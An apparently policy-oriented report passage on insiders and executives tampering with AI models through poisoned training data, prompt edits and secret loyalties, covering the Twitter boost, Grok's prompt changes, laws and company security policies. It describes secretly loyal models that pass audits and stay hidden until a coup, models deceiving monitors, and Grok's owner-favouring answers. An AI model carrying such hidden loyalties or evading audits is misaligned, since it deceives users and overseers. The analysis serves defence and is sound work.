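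A company can also trace harm back to the training examples that caused it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) looks at the change each example would make to a model's weights. Examples that have nothing in common on the surface can push the weights in similar directions, so a company can rank a dataset by this measure and remove the worst tenth. The method is imperfect, since some examples from a dataset known to cause misalignment looked beneficial. It also presumably works best when the company knows what harm to look for, so it would be poorly suited to finding a loyalty to one unnamed person.

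If the harm comes to light later, good records let the company find who submitted the data and who approved it, list every model trained on it, and check everything else those two people submitted. Knowing this gives an employee a reason not to tamper with the data. That reason is weaker for someone who expects to have left the country by then or who can plausibly claim an honest mistake.

### Davidson's three plans

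How much a company can do about poisoned data depends on what it has already secured. In a rough Forethought note on catastrophic data poisoning, Davidson distinguishes three situations a company could be in.

| | Prevents swapping of models and prompts | Audits the finished model | Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
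| Plan C | Not reliably | Yes | No |

Under Plan C, an insider has little reason to poison data because it would be easier to train a disloyal model separately and substitute it after the audit, or to change the prompt. Better audits can't prevent either. Under Plan B, the insider has to get disloyal behavior past an audit, but the auditors don't know what data the model was trained on. Plan A gives them that data as well, and Davidson regards it as the only sensible long-term solution.

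He suspects, but offers no evidence, that leading companies are on Plan C. He thinks it more likely than not that companies will have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because very capable AI could speed up the engineering. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, he expects Plan B instead. He would therefore put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C, where the problem is security rather than machine learning.

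Relying on AI to build the tracking system in time is risky. A model that is already disloyal could help build the system meant to record what other AI agents learn from. Data from before the system existed would also have no reliable history. Davidson himself notes that companies may need to start on the infrastructure well in advance.

A company could begin by tracking its post-training data, which is far smaller than the pre-training corpus and gives an insider the greatest advantage over an outsider. Carefully tracking a few million conversations would probably reduce insider risk more than loosely tracking trillions of tokens of web text.

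### What developers have disclosed

Google's paper is the most detailed account from a large developer, and it is more than two years old. Google gave every version of a dataset a unique identifier, recorded its owner, location and hash, among other things, and could trace a training job to the exact version it had used. But Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that these records did not yet establish whether anyone had tampered with the data, and that Google was still investigating signatures for datasets. They also found it difficult to add such records to existing training systems. Google may well have finished this work since.

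Anthropic has revealed more about its audits than about its data controls. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that existing Claude models help to generate training data for new ones, write research code and monitor AI agents on the company's systems, so a disloyal model could already pass its flaw on to new models. To test its pre-release audit, the company trained three models to sabotage it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not flag two normal models. The three models had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the test provides little evidence about whether the audit would catch a model that an insider had prepared for it.

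As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have shown publicly that it can trace every training batch to an approved source. Open-1B comes closest to the full design, but it is a small model trained on public text by a company with an interest in selling verification. It had neither the private post-training data nor the large staff with competing projects that make insider tampering hard to prevent.

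A developer could provide better evidence without publishing its data by reporting what share of the training tokens at each stage came from signed manifests. It could also have a trusted team try to slip harmless marked files into a real pipeline, then publish how many the controls blocked, only recorded or missed.

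## Changes ordered or made by executives

Most of the controls described so far depend on someone who can refuse or report a change. They work poorly against a chief executive, who can dismiss the person who refuses, exempt a project from the rules or rewrite the rules. Even a two-person rule gives little protection, because every possible second person ultimately reports to the chief executive.

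How an executive makes a change matters. An executive may openly set a policy, such as by announcing that a chatbot will trust newspapers less. They may also order a change that staff know about and users don't, or use personal access to alter a prompt or a model without telling the usual reviewers. A change that bypasses review is unauthorized if the company's rules also bind its chief executive. A secretly ordered change is authorized, but it can still breach integrity, which rules out both secret and unauthorized changes. Banerjee and Aarne don't specify who must be unaware of a change for it to count as secret. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is more precise about loyalties, which it counts as secret if nobody has disclosed them to operators, auditors or users.

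### The boost to Musk's posts on Twitter

On February 12, 2023, Elon Musk and President Biden both tweeted support for the same Super Bowl team. Biden's post drew nearly 29 million views. Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous October and was running it, drew about 9.1 million and deleted his post. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, Musk flew back to the Bay Area that night to demand an explanation, and his deputies told the engineers they would all lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it.

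By Monday afternoon Twitter had released code that exempted Musk's posts from the filters on its ranked feed and from the rules that stop one account from flooding it. The code also multiplied the posts' score by 1,000. Staff called this increase a "power user multiplier", although it applied only to Musk. Twitter later lowered the factor, but Platformer's sources said that some boost remained.

The engineers had a real fault to look for. By some internal estimates, Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as they should have. A repair would have helped every account with the same problem, but the multiplier applied only to Musk's account and did not fix the fault.

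Musk called the article "bogus", according to *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023). He said that a bug had briefly made replies as prominent as ordinary posts, and that six months of data on his views and likes showed no boost. The reporters stood by their story.

Some outside data supports Platformer's account. Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology found that Musk's views rose 737%, to about eight times their earlier level, in the hours when the change reportedly took place (Nickels, 2023, *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*). His daily views nearly tripled. A score 1,000 times higher doesn't bring 1,000 times as many views, because a post already at the top of the feed can't rise any further. Graham's figures are good evidence that something changed, but they don't show why. Musk replies to people often,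 so the bug he described would also have raised his views. Musk's own six-month comparison is weaker evidence, since a boost lasting a few days could easily disappear in it. Platformer's account is more convincing because it draws on interviews and internal documents.

If this account is right, the change was authorized, since the chief executive ordered it and the company's engineers built and released it. Code review and a tamper-evident log would have recorded it as an ordinary approved release. Users learned of it because their feeds filled with Musk's posts and because staff talked to reporters.

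### Grok's prompts and Musk's complaints

Musk was more open about changing Grok. When the chatbot called "misinformation and disinformation" the greatest threat to Western civilization, he promised to "fix that by morning", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Its new answer was low fertility rates, a favorite concern of his. It isn't clear what xAI edited to change the answer, but it seems very unlikely that staff acted without his approval.

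The New York Times tested how far such changes had moved Grok. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok with system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16, 2025 prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". Musk then complained about Grok's answers on this subject, and in early July xAI added the instruction about "politically incorrect" claims. With the new prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

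According to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half of the answers had moved to the right by July 11, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. That is at least 21 questions to the right and about 14 to the left, so the prompt gave even the owner only imprecise control. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that most of the slant came from the prompt rather than the weights.

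Rerunning old prompts is a good method, but it requires the complete text. If the Times relied on the prompts xAI had published, it would have missed the old instructions that returned on July 7, at least one of which was never in the public repository.

These edits were authorized, and users could read most of them. The February 2025 edit also suited Musk, but xAI said it was unauthorized. Who benefits from a change therefore doesn't establish whether the company approved it.

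### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok answered "Israel". Its visible reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject and the comment that his stance "could provide context, given his influence".

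The behavior was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran a broader search and produced a long comparison of both sides. The system prompt didn't mention Musk, and neither did the search tool's instructions as Grok recited them. Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended the behavior. He guessed that it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it, which xAI later gave as the cause.

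The Decoder reported that by July 13 xAI had added a comment to the prompt saying this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model itself was coming. Two days later, xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

xAI's explanation is believable. Someone who wanted to plant a loyalty to Musk would hardly have chosen one that displayed its searches to the user and vanished when the question changed by a word or two. But outsiders can't examine the training data, and a model that had learned to agree with Musk from examples that rewarded it might look similar. On the evidence available, nobody authorized this behavior because nobody decided on it.

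Grok's answers continued to favor its owner in other ways. That November they described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, and posts containing such praise then began to disappear, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. This may have had a different cause, but a company has less reason to look for a bias that favors the person running it than for one that embarrasses him.

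| Change | Authorized within the company? | How users could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Boost to Musk's Twitter posts, 2023 | Yes, on Musk's order, according to Platformer | Staff told reporters; Musk denied it |
| Political instructions to Grok, July 2025 | Yes | xAI published the wording |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | No decision known | The searches were visible, and xAI later explained them |
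| Instruction to stop relying on Musk's views, July 2025 | Yes | xAI announced and published it |

No AI company's chief executive is publicly known to have personally bypassed review. xAI's statement about the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt did not rule out that its chief executive, Elon Musk, had done so, but the evidence pointing to him is circumstantial.

### Why a leader might want a loyal model

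Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives face weaker constraints than other insiders because they can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that is supposed to catch them. Banerjee and Aarne also expect the temptation to grow if a company suddenly pulls ahead, because its leaders would then control a system far more powerful than a chatbot. A chief executive could use such a system to shape public debate and policy, or to run agents that serve the executive's personal interests.

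Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. Volkswagen's fraud is the closest of the three to a planted backdoor. Software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Outside researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

An executive would probably still need help. Junior researchers have the hands-on access to training data and weights, and Banerjee and Aarne note that these researchers' actions attract less attention than an executive's. At present, a chief executive who wanted a disloyal model would have to recruit some of these researchers or deceive them about the purpose of the work.

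Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle and a larger one, the need for many people's cooperation. Anyone seizing a country has so far depended on soldiers, officials and others who could refuse. If AI systems did their work, a very small group might need no one else's consent. A head of state could demand AI that openly obeyed him alone. The leader of an AI company has no such authority and would need models that were secretly loyal instead. The company would build this loyalty into its models, the models would pass the government's security tests, and the army would put them in charge of its robots and weapons. The loyalty would stay hidden until the leader was ready to seize power.

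The argument depends on several conditions that may never all hold at once. The AI would have to be good enough to replace soldiers and officials, and a government would have to rely heavily on one company's models. The loyalty would have to survive years of testing and use, but the loyalties researchers have planted so far are narrow and unreliable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend making these conditions less likely, for example by buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That would help even if every audit failed, unless the suppliers' models shared the same loyalty.

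A hidden loyalty in a model's weights could also outlast the leader's dismissal, and the new management might not know it was there. With ordinary authority, Musk could change Grok's prompt as long as he ran the company, but a successor could change it back.

### Whether owners can tamper with their own product

One view is that a chatbot's owner may slant its answers, just as a newspaper's owner may choose its editorial line and leave readers who dislike it to buy another paper. On this view, an employee who slants the answers without permission makes a decision that belongs to the owner. Owners may also have a commercial reason to slant the answers. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports, citing the Times, that Musk adjusted Grok to satisfy users who wanted more right-wing content.

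xAI made a related argument when it challenged Colorado's AI law in court in 2026. According to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*, its complaint said that the law would force it to promote "the State's ideological views". That is a serious concern, since a government that could dictate a chatbot's opinions would be more dangerous than an owner who does. But a right to resist the state's preferences doesn't include a right to hide one's own from users. The complaint also described Grok as answering only to evidence and reason, free of ideological bias. A company can't easily defend a slant as its editorial line while denying that it has one.

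Concealment is therefore the best place to draw the line between legitimate and illegitimate changes. Banerjee and Aarne warn that the distinction between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" is already blurred in human organizations and that autonomous AI could erase it. Disclosure preserves some of the distinction, because users can allow for a chatbot's published conservative or liberal outlook, as newspaper readers do, but not for an instruction they have never seen. By this standard, xAI's published July instructions were legitimate, however bad their effects, and the boost on Twitter was not, even though the chief executive ordered it.

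Disclosure doesn't excuse every change. A published instruction to give false medical advice would still harm people, and an army that bought robots loyal to their manufacturer's founder would be no safer for knowing about that loyalty. The editorial argument is strongest when a system expresses opinions and much weaker when it takes actions.

### Remedies a chief executive could override

An executive who can rewrite the published rules for a model's behavior isn't bound by them, but getting around them means either changing them publicly or breaking them secretly. Staff and testers can then cite the specific rule that was changed or broken. This only works if the rules are specific, since almost any edit is compatible with a promise to be "maximally truth-seeking". Outsiders could test a rule that the model treats the company's owners like anyone else by asking it the same questions about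 Musk and other chief executives and comparing the answers.

A stronger remedy is to give someone outside management the right to approve changes. The servers could require two signatures on every system prompt, one from the company and one from an independent trustee whom the chief executive can't dismiss. The trustee would confirm only that the company had published the edit, without judging its politics. An executive could order engineers to remove the signature check, but users' devices would detect the removal if they verified the servers' software, as Apple's do. Like other second approvals, this would work much better for prompts than for training data. No leading developer appears to have given an outsider such a right.

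A board can dismiss a chief executive, but only if it is independent and willing. Musk dissolved Twitter's board when he bought the company and became its sole director, so in February 2023 employees had no one above him to complain to. Independence may not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but agreed to take him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A board also sees mainly what management shows it, so the head of security would need to report to the board directly, and management would need the board's approval to dismiss that person.

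Outside auditors are harder to pressure than employees, though management usually chooses them and decides what they can see. Graham could check Musk's figures because Twitter still gave researchers free access to its data, but it had already announced plans to charge at least $100 a month. Evaluators embedded in a company, as some now are at Anthropic and OpenAI, can see more. Their contracts should let them announce that the company has restricted or dismissed them, since an executive could otherwise end an awkward audit without outsiders knowing.

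Protected reporting by staff has the best record of any remedy in these cases, because staff revealed the boost on Twitter, but executives attack it directly. According to Mollman, Musk said that the source was a disgruntled employee who had already accepted a job at Google, and that Twitter would sue. The reporters called his post "completely false". Days before the Super Bowl, according to Platformer, Musk had fired a senior engineer who told him that his view counts were falling partly because people were losing interest in him. A company's promise not to retaliate gives staff little protection from the person who runs it, so the protection has to come from the law or from a body that the chief executive doesn't control.

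A secret change is also more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose each person involved has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 80 people, as at Twitter, the chance that at least one reports it is 80%. With four people, it is 8%. The 2% is invented, and colleagues influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the effect. As AI agents take over more of the engineering, an executive will need fewer people to make a secret change, so fewer will be able to expose it. A company could compensate by requiring its agents to log requests for such changes where the board or an outside auditor can read them, and by preventing the chief executive from turning off the log.

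## What laws and company security policies require

A chief executive can override a company's rules but not the law, so legal duties could help most where internal controls are weakest. Current laws do little about tampering. California and New York require the largest developers to describe how they protect model weights from unauthorized changes, including changes by staff. But neither state's requirement mentions training data or system prompts, and developers have to report altered weights only if someone dies or is injured. The EU's rules mention insiders and sabotage but focus on theft.

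### California and New York

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

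This wording covers both tampering and theft, whether by staff or outsiders. The law doesn't define "unreleased". It probably means weights that the public can't download, because the law has a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others. If it meant weights of models not yet in service, the duty would end when a model launched.

The reporting duty is much narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but unauthorized modification of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The 2025 edits to Grok's prompt would not have qualified, since they didn't change the weights and injured nobody. The changes to weights that Tian Keyu's former colleagues alleged at ByteDance would not have qualified either.

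Another type of incident could include a secret loyalty even if nobody was hurt. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The company would have to report the model's behavior, but the report would not need to identify who caused it.

The public might never hear of such a report. It is exempt from California's public records law, and the state's emergency services office will publish only anonymized, aggregated information each year, starting in 2027.

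New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same wording on weights and the same injury condition. The reporting rules in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) take effect on January 1, 2027, and give developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

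An earlier version of the New York law would have covered more incidents, including events that injured no one but gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The law firm Alston & Bird listed unauthorized use of a model and critical control failures among the events that could count. If an engineer bypassed the approval system for model weights, that might have counted too. A New York State Senate bill introduced in May 2026 would require the state to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028.

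Both states also require a large developer to comply with its own framework and forbid materially false statements about its compliance. The duty to comply may be the most useful provision against tampering by executives. If a company's framework includes a two-person rule for changes to the weights and its chief executive ignores it, the company has broken the law even if nobody was hurt. However, a company can avoid this legal risk by promising less in its framework.

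California also protects whistleblowers, while Morrison Foerster notes that New York's act does not. But California's protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who saw an executive slant a system prompt might have to rely on general employment law.

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage in the Act, mentions leaks, unauthorized releases, unauthorized access and theft. It suggests securing data sets as well as weights, algorithms and servers. Another passage, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76*, names data poisoning but refers to attacks by "malicious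 third parties", which does not obviously include employees.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes in more detail one way to comply with the Act. Companies may comply in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and Meta declined to sign the code. Signatories commit to security against "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". That list doesn't include modification, though an insider who alters weights without permission may also have gained unauthorized access. Each signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders. An appendix requires protection against insider threats, including sabotage by AI models.

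The code exempts companies from applying its security commitments to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, which shows how far the code was designed around theft. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little from a model worse than a free one, but not for tampering. An older, cheaper model might answer millions of people a day, and an insider could slant its answers just as harmfully whether or not a better model was available for download.

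Signatories of the code must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which could include an insider breaking into the systems that hold the weights. An unauthorized political instruction in a system prompt would probably not count as a serious incident unless it led to serious harm or violated fundamental rights. But the regulator receives the system prompt before a model goes on the market, so it would at least have an approved text to compare with a suspicious one.

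### US and Chinese standards

Voluntary US guidance covers tampering better than the state laws do. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-218A, a guide to secure development of generative AI. It recommends protecting training data and weights from unauthorized modification, and checking the integrity of the data before use. NIST's general catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, includes "dual authorization" (a two-person rule), but NIST leaves it out of the standard sets of controls for federal systems.

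More recent federal measures are less specific about tampering. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress that April concerns the unauthorized acquisition of models, which is theft rather than tampering. Federal purchasing rules can cover prompts, but only for vendors that sell to the government.

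China's standards are more specific about training data. Its 2024 security requirements for generative AI services, TC260-003, became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654, in 2025. They include checks on data sources and a rule that the same person may not both label and review data in one task. This limited two-person rule is mainly meant to keep illegal or politically unacceptable content out of models, but it would also hinder an insider. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report larger cybersecurity incidents within hours, including those with human causes.

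| | Weights | Training data | System prompts | Duty to report insider tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework must address modification by staff | Not named | Not named | Altered weights, if someone dies or is injured |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same | Not named | Not named | Same condition, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code | Mainly release, access and theft | Data sets named in a recital | Regulator receives the text | If it amounts to a serious incident |
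| NIST's AI guide | Protection from modification | Protection and integrity checks | Not named | None |
| Chinese standards and reporting rules | New assessment after important updates | Source checks, separate labelling and review | Not named | If the incident is large enough |

### Company security policies

The leading companies' policies differ in how they treat insiders. The wording below comes from documents dated February 2025 to February 2026, and companies revise these policies often.

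Anthropic is the most explicit about whom it excludes. Its February 2026 risk report, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, places "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, one of the company's security standards. Anthropic wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025 it defined this group as insiders who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process model weights, which makes them the people best placed to alter the weights. Anthropic's competitors may well be unable to defend against such insiders either.

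OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the broadest wording. It calls for safeguards that are "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external) and model misalignment risks". That sentence doesn't exclude any type of insider, but it is too general to establish whether one engineer can change a system prompt alone.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework ties its recommended security to RAND's levels, so it shares their focus on stolen weights. Its discussion of "high-stakes internal deployments" concerns a model undermining human control, not an employee tampering with a model.

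Meta's February 2025 framework would restrict its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and protect them against hacking and theft. It does not discuss malicious employees separately, though limiting access would also limit tampering. xAI's August 2025 framework is meant to prevent critical model information from being "stolen by a motivated non-state actor". That could include theft by an employee acting alone, but not tampering. xAI published the framework three months after the unauthorized May edit to Grok's prompt.

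The public debate has a similar emphasis. After the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers wanted tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls mainly limit what employees can learn.

### Applying RAND's levels to integrity

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop. A company at level 1 should stop amateurs, and one at level 2 should stop professional hackers making a modest effort. Level 3 covers criminal groups and insiders, level 4 covers routine operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 covers those agencies' highest-priority operations.

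The final EU code lets companies set their own security goal and mentions RAND's report only as an example of relevant guidance. An older compliance template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, required at least RAND's security level 3 and was apparently based on a draft of the code. A later template (METR, 2025) lists weight encryption, limits on unmonitored internal access and measures against insiders.

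Some measures against theft also help against tampering, such as reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and checking a server's software before giving it the keys to decrypt a model. But a company could meet level 3 for theft and still let dozens of researchers edit its training data without approval, because the levels were written to protect weights.

Limits on outgoing data are the clearest example of a security measure that hinders theft but not tampering. A model with 5 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes. If a company lets no more than 1 megabyte per second leave its data center, a thief would need almost four months to copy the model. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment totaled roughly 1.7 megabytes. The limit wouldn't apply to an insider adding those documents, because the data is going in, and even at 1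 megabyte per second the transfer would take only two seconds.

Similarly, encryption prevents a thief from reading a stolen file, but it doesn't prevent tampering by an employee whose job includes retraining the model, because that employee needs software that can decrypt the weights and save new ones. To rate its protection against tampering, a company would have to ask what the least trustworthy person with access could change alone, and how soon someone else would notice. The answers could be very different for prompts, data and weights, so a single rating for the whole company would hide the weakest of them.

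Integrity is easier to protect than secrecy in one respect. A company can't make stolen weights secret again, but it can replace altered weights with a clean copy if it discovers the change and knows which copy is clean.

### The proposal for reports on internal use

Companies often use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an April 2026 proposal from five policy researchers, describes a single type of report on this internal use that would satisfy the Californian, New York and EU rules. Companies would cover misbehaving AI and malicious insiders separately, giving evidence on the means, motive and opportunity of each.

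Evidence about insiders' means includes how much more an internal model could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks than a public model could. Evidence about motive includes background checks, violations of security rules (malicious or not) and the number of employees flagged as a concern. For opportunity, the company would report roughly how many people can query a model, fine-tune it or access its weights, and how many can use versions with weaker safety filters. It would also describe its logs, its multi-person approvals and any tests in which someone played a malicious insider.

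The proposal recommends filing this evidence with regulators in a confidential annex. Details of monitoring and vetting could show a malicious employee how to avoid them, which is also why companies rarely publish security test results. This is a good argument for withholding how an alarm works, but a weaker one for withholding simple totals. An insider would gain little from learning that 40 people can fine-tune a model, but the public could compare that number across companies and years.

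The form would need additions to be of much use against tampering. The number of people who can fine-tune a model is relevant, but the proposal does not require companies to report how many can alter training data or edit a live prompt without a second person. It also lists an updated system prompt among the minor changes that don't by themselves require a new assessment. That is sensible for ordinary edits, but it would let a company file every report on time without mentioning an incident like Grok's.

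The researchers acknowledge that reports can't replace technical safeguards and are useful only if regulators can assess them. They also want each company to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions. For insider risk, a company could do this by reporting how often a trusted tester managed to make an unauthorized change.

### What an offender faces

An insider who sabotages a US company's systems can go to prison. *Texas Man Formerly Employed by Ohio Company Convicted of Damaging Source Code*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, describes the case of Davis Lu, a software developer who had worked for the same company since 2007. After a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and access, he began sabotaging the company's systems. By August 2019, his code was crashing servers and preventing people from logging in, and he had deleted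 colleagues' profiles.

He had also written a "kill switch" that would lock everyone out if the company disabled his account. It took effect when he lost his job on September 9, 2019, and affected thousands of users around the world. Prosecutors put the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars. In March 2025, a jury convicted him of intentionally damaging protected computers, a crime that carries up to ten years in prison. In August 2025, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release.

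The evidence against Lu was unusually good. He had named the kill switch with an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory" that included his initials, and he had searched the internet for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly. Even so, more than five years passed between the lockout and the verdict. An insider who altered a few hundred training examples would leave much less evidence.

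The law is less clear about people who misuse access they were given. The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to obtain information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a license plate for money had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. The court left open whether a written policy can put part of a system off limits or whether there must be a technical barrier.

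Lu's offense falls under a different part of the statute, which punishes intentional damage "without authorization" and defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data or a program. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, an IT administrator who had deleted his employer's files and argued that his job allowed him to delete files. The court held that permission to delete files for routine work did not authorize him to cause damage.

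This reasoning could apply to an engineer who poisons a dataset or secretly rewrites a prompt. The cost of investigating and retraining could easily exceed the $5,000 in losses that can make the offense a felony. But the established cases involve crashes and deleted files, and no US court appears to have decided whether making a working model politically biased or disloyal counts as damage. A chief executive would also have a defense that Lu and Thomas lacked, because the company arguably authorized whatever its leader ordered.

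Damaging computer systems is a crime in China, but the only publicly recorded legal action in the ByteDance case is a civil suit. Tian later raised millions of dollars for his own company. The threat of being fired and having to pay damages may deter an intern but would hardly deter someone working for a foreign intelligence service.

### Whether embedded evaluators would see tampering

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information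 and ask for delays.

Evaluators with access similar to an employee's could still miss tampering. Tian's colleagues, who worked on the same machines, say they searched for months before finding his scripts. A handful of evaluators can't read every change that thousands of employees and their AI agents make. The evaluators would need the change logs, the original training data and permission to examine both, and neither announcement specifically promises this.

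Evaluators could test whether a company follows its own rules by checking a random sample of prompt changes for a second approval. If 5% of all changes skipped that approval, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one change in 1,000 skipped it, the chance would be 6%. Evaluators are therefore much more likely to discover that employees routinely ignore a rule than to catch a single careful saboteur, but that discovery still matters because a saboteur could exploit the ignored rule.

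Embedded evaluators would also have to be free to report what they found. For independent evaluators testing models already on the market, the EU code bars retaliation and generally limits delays in publishing findings to 30 business days. A similar limit in embedded evaluators' contracts would make it harder for a company to suppress a finding about its own executives. At OpenAI, an agreed scope that covers only model behavior could keep evaluators from seeing such evidence.
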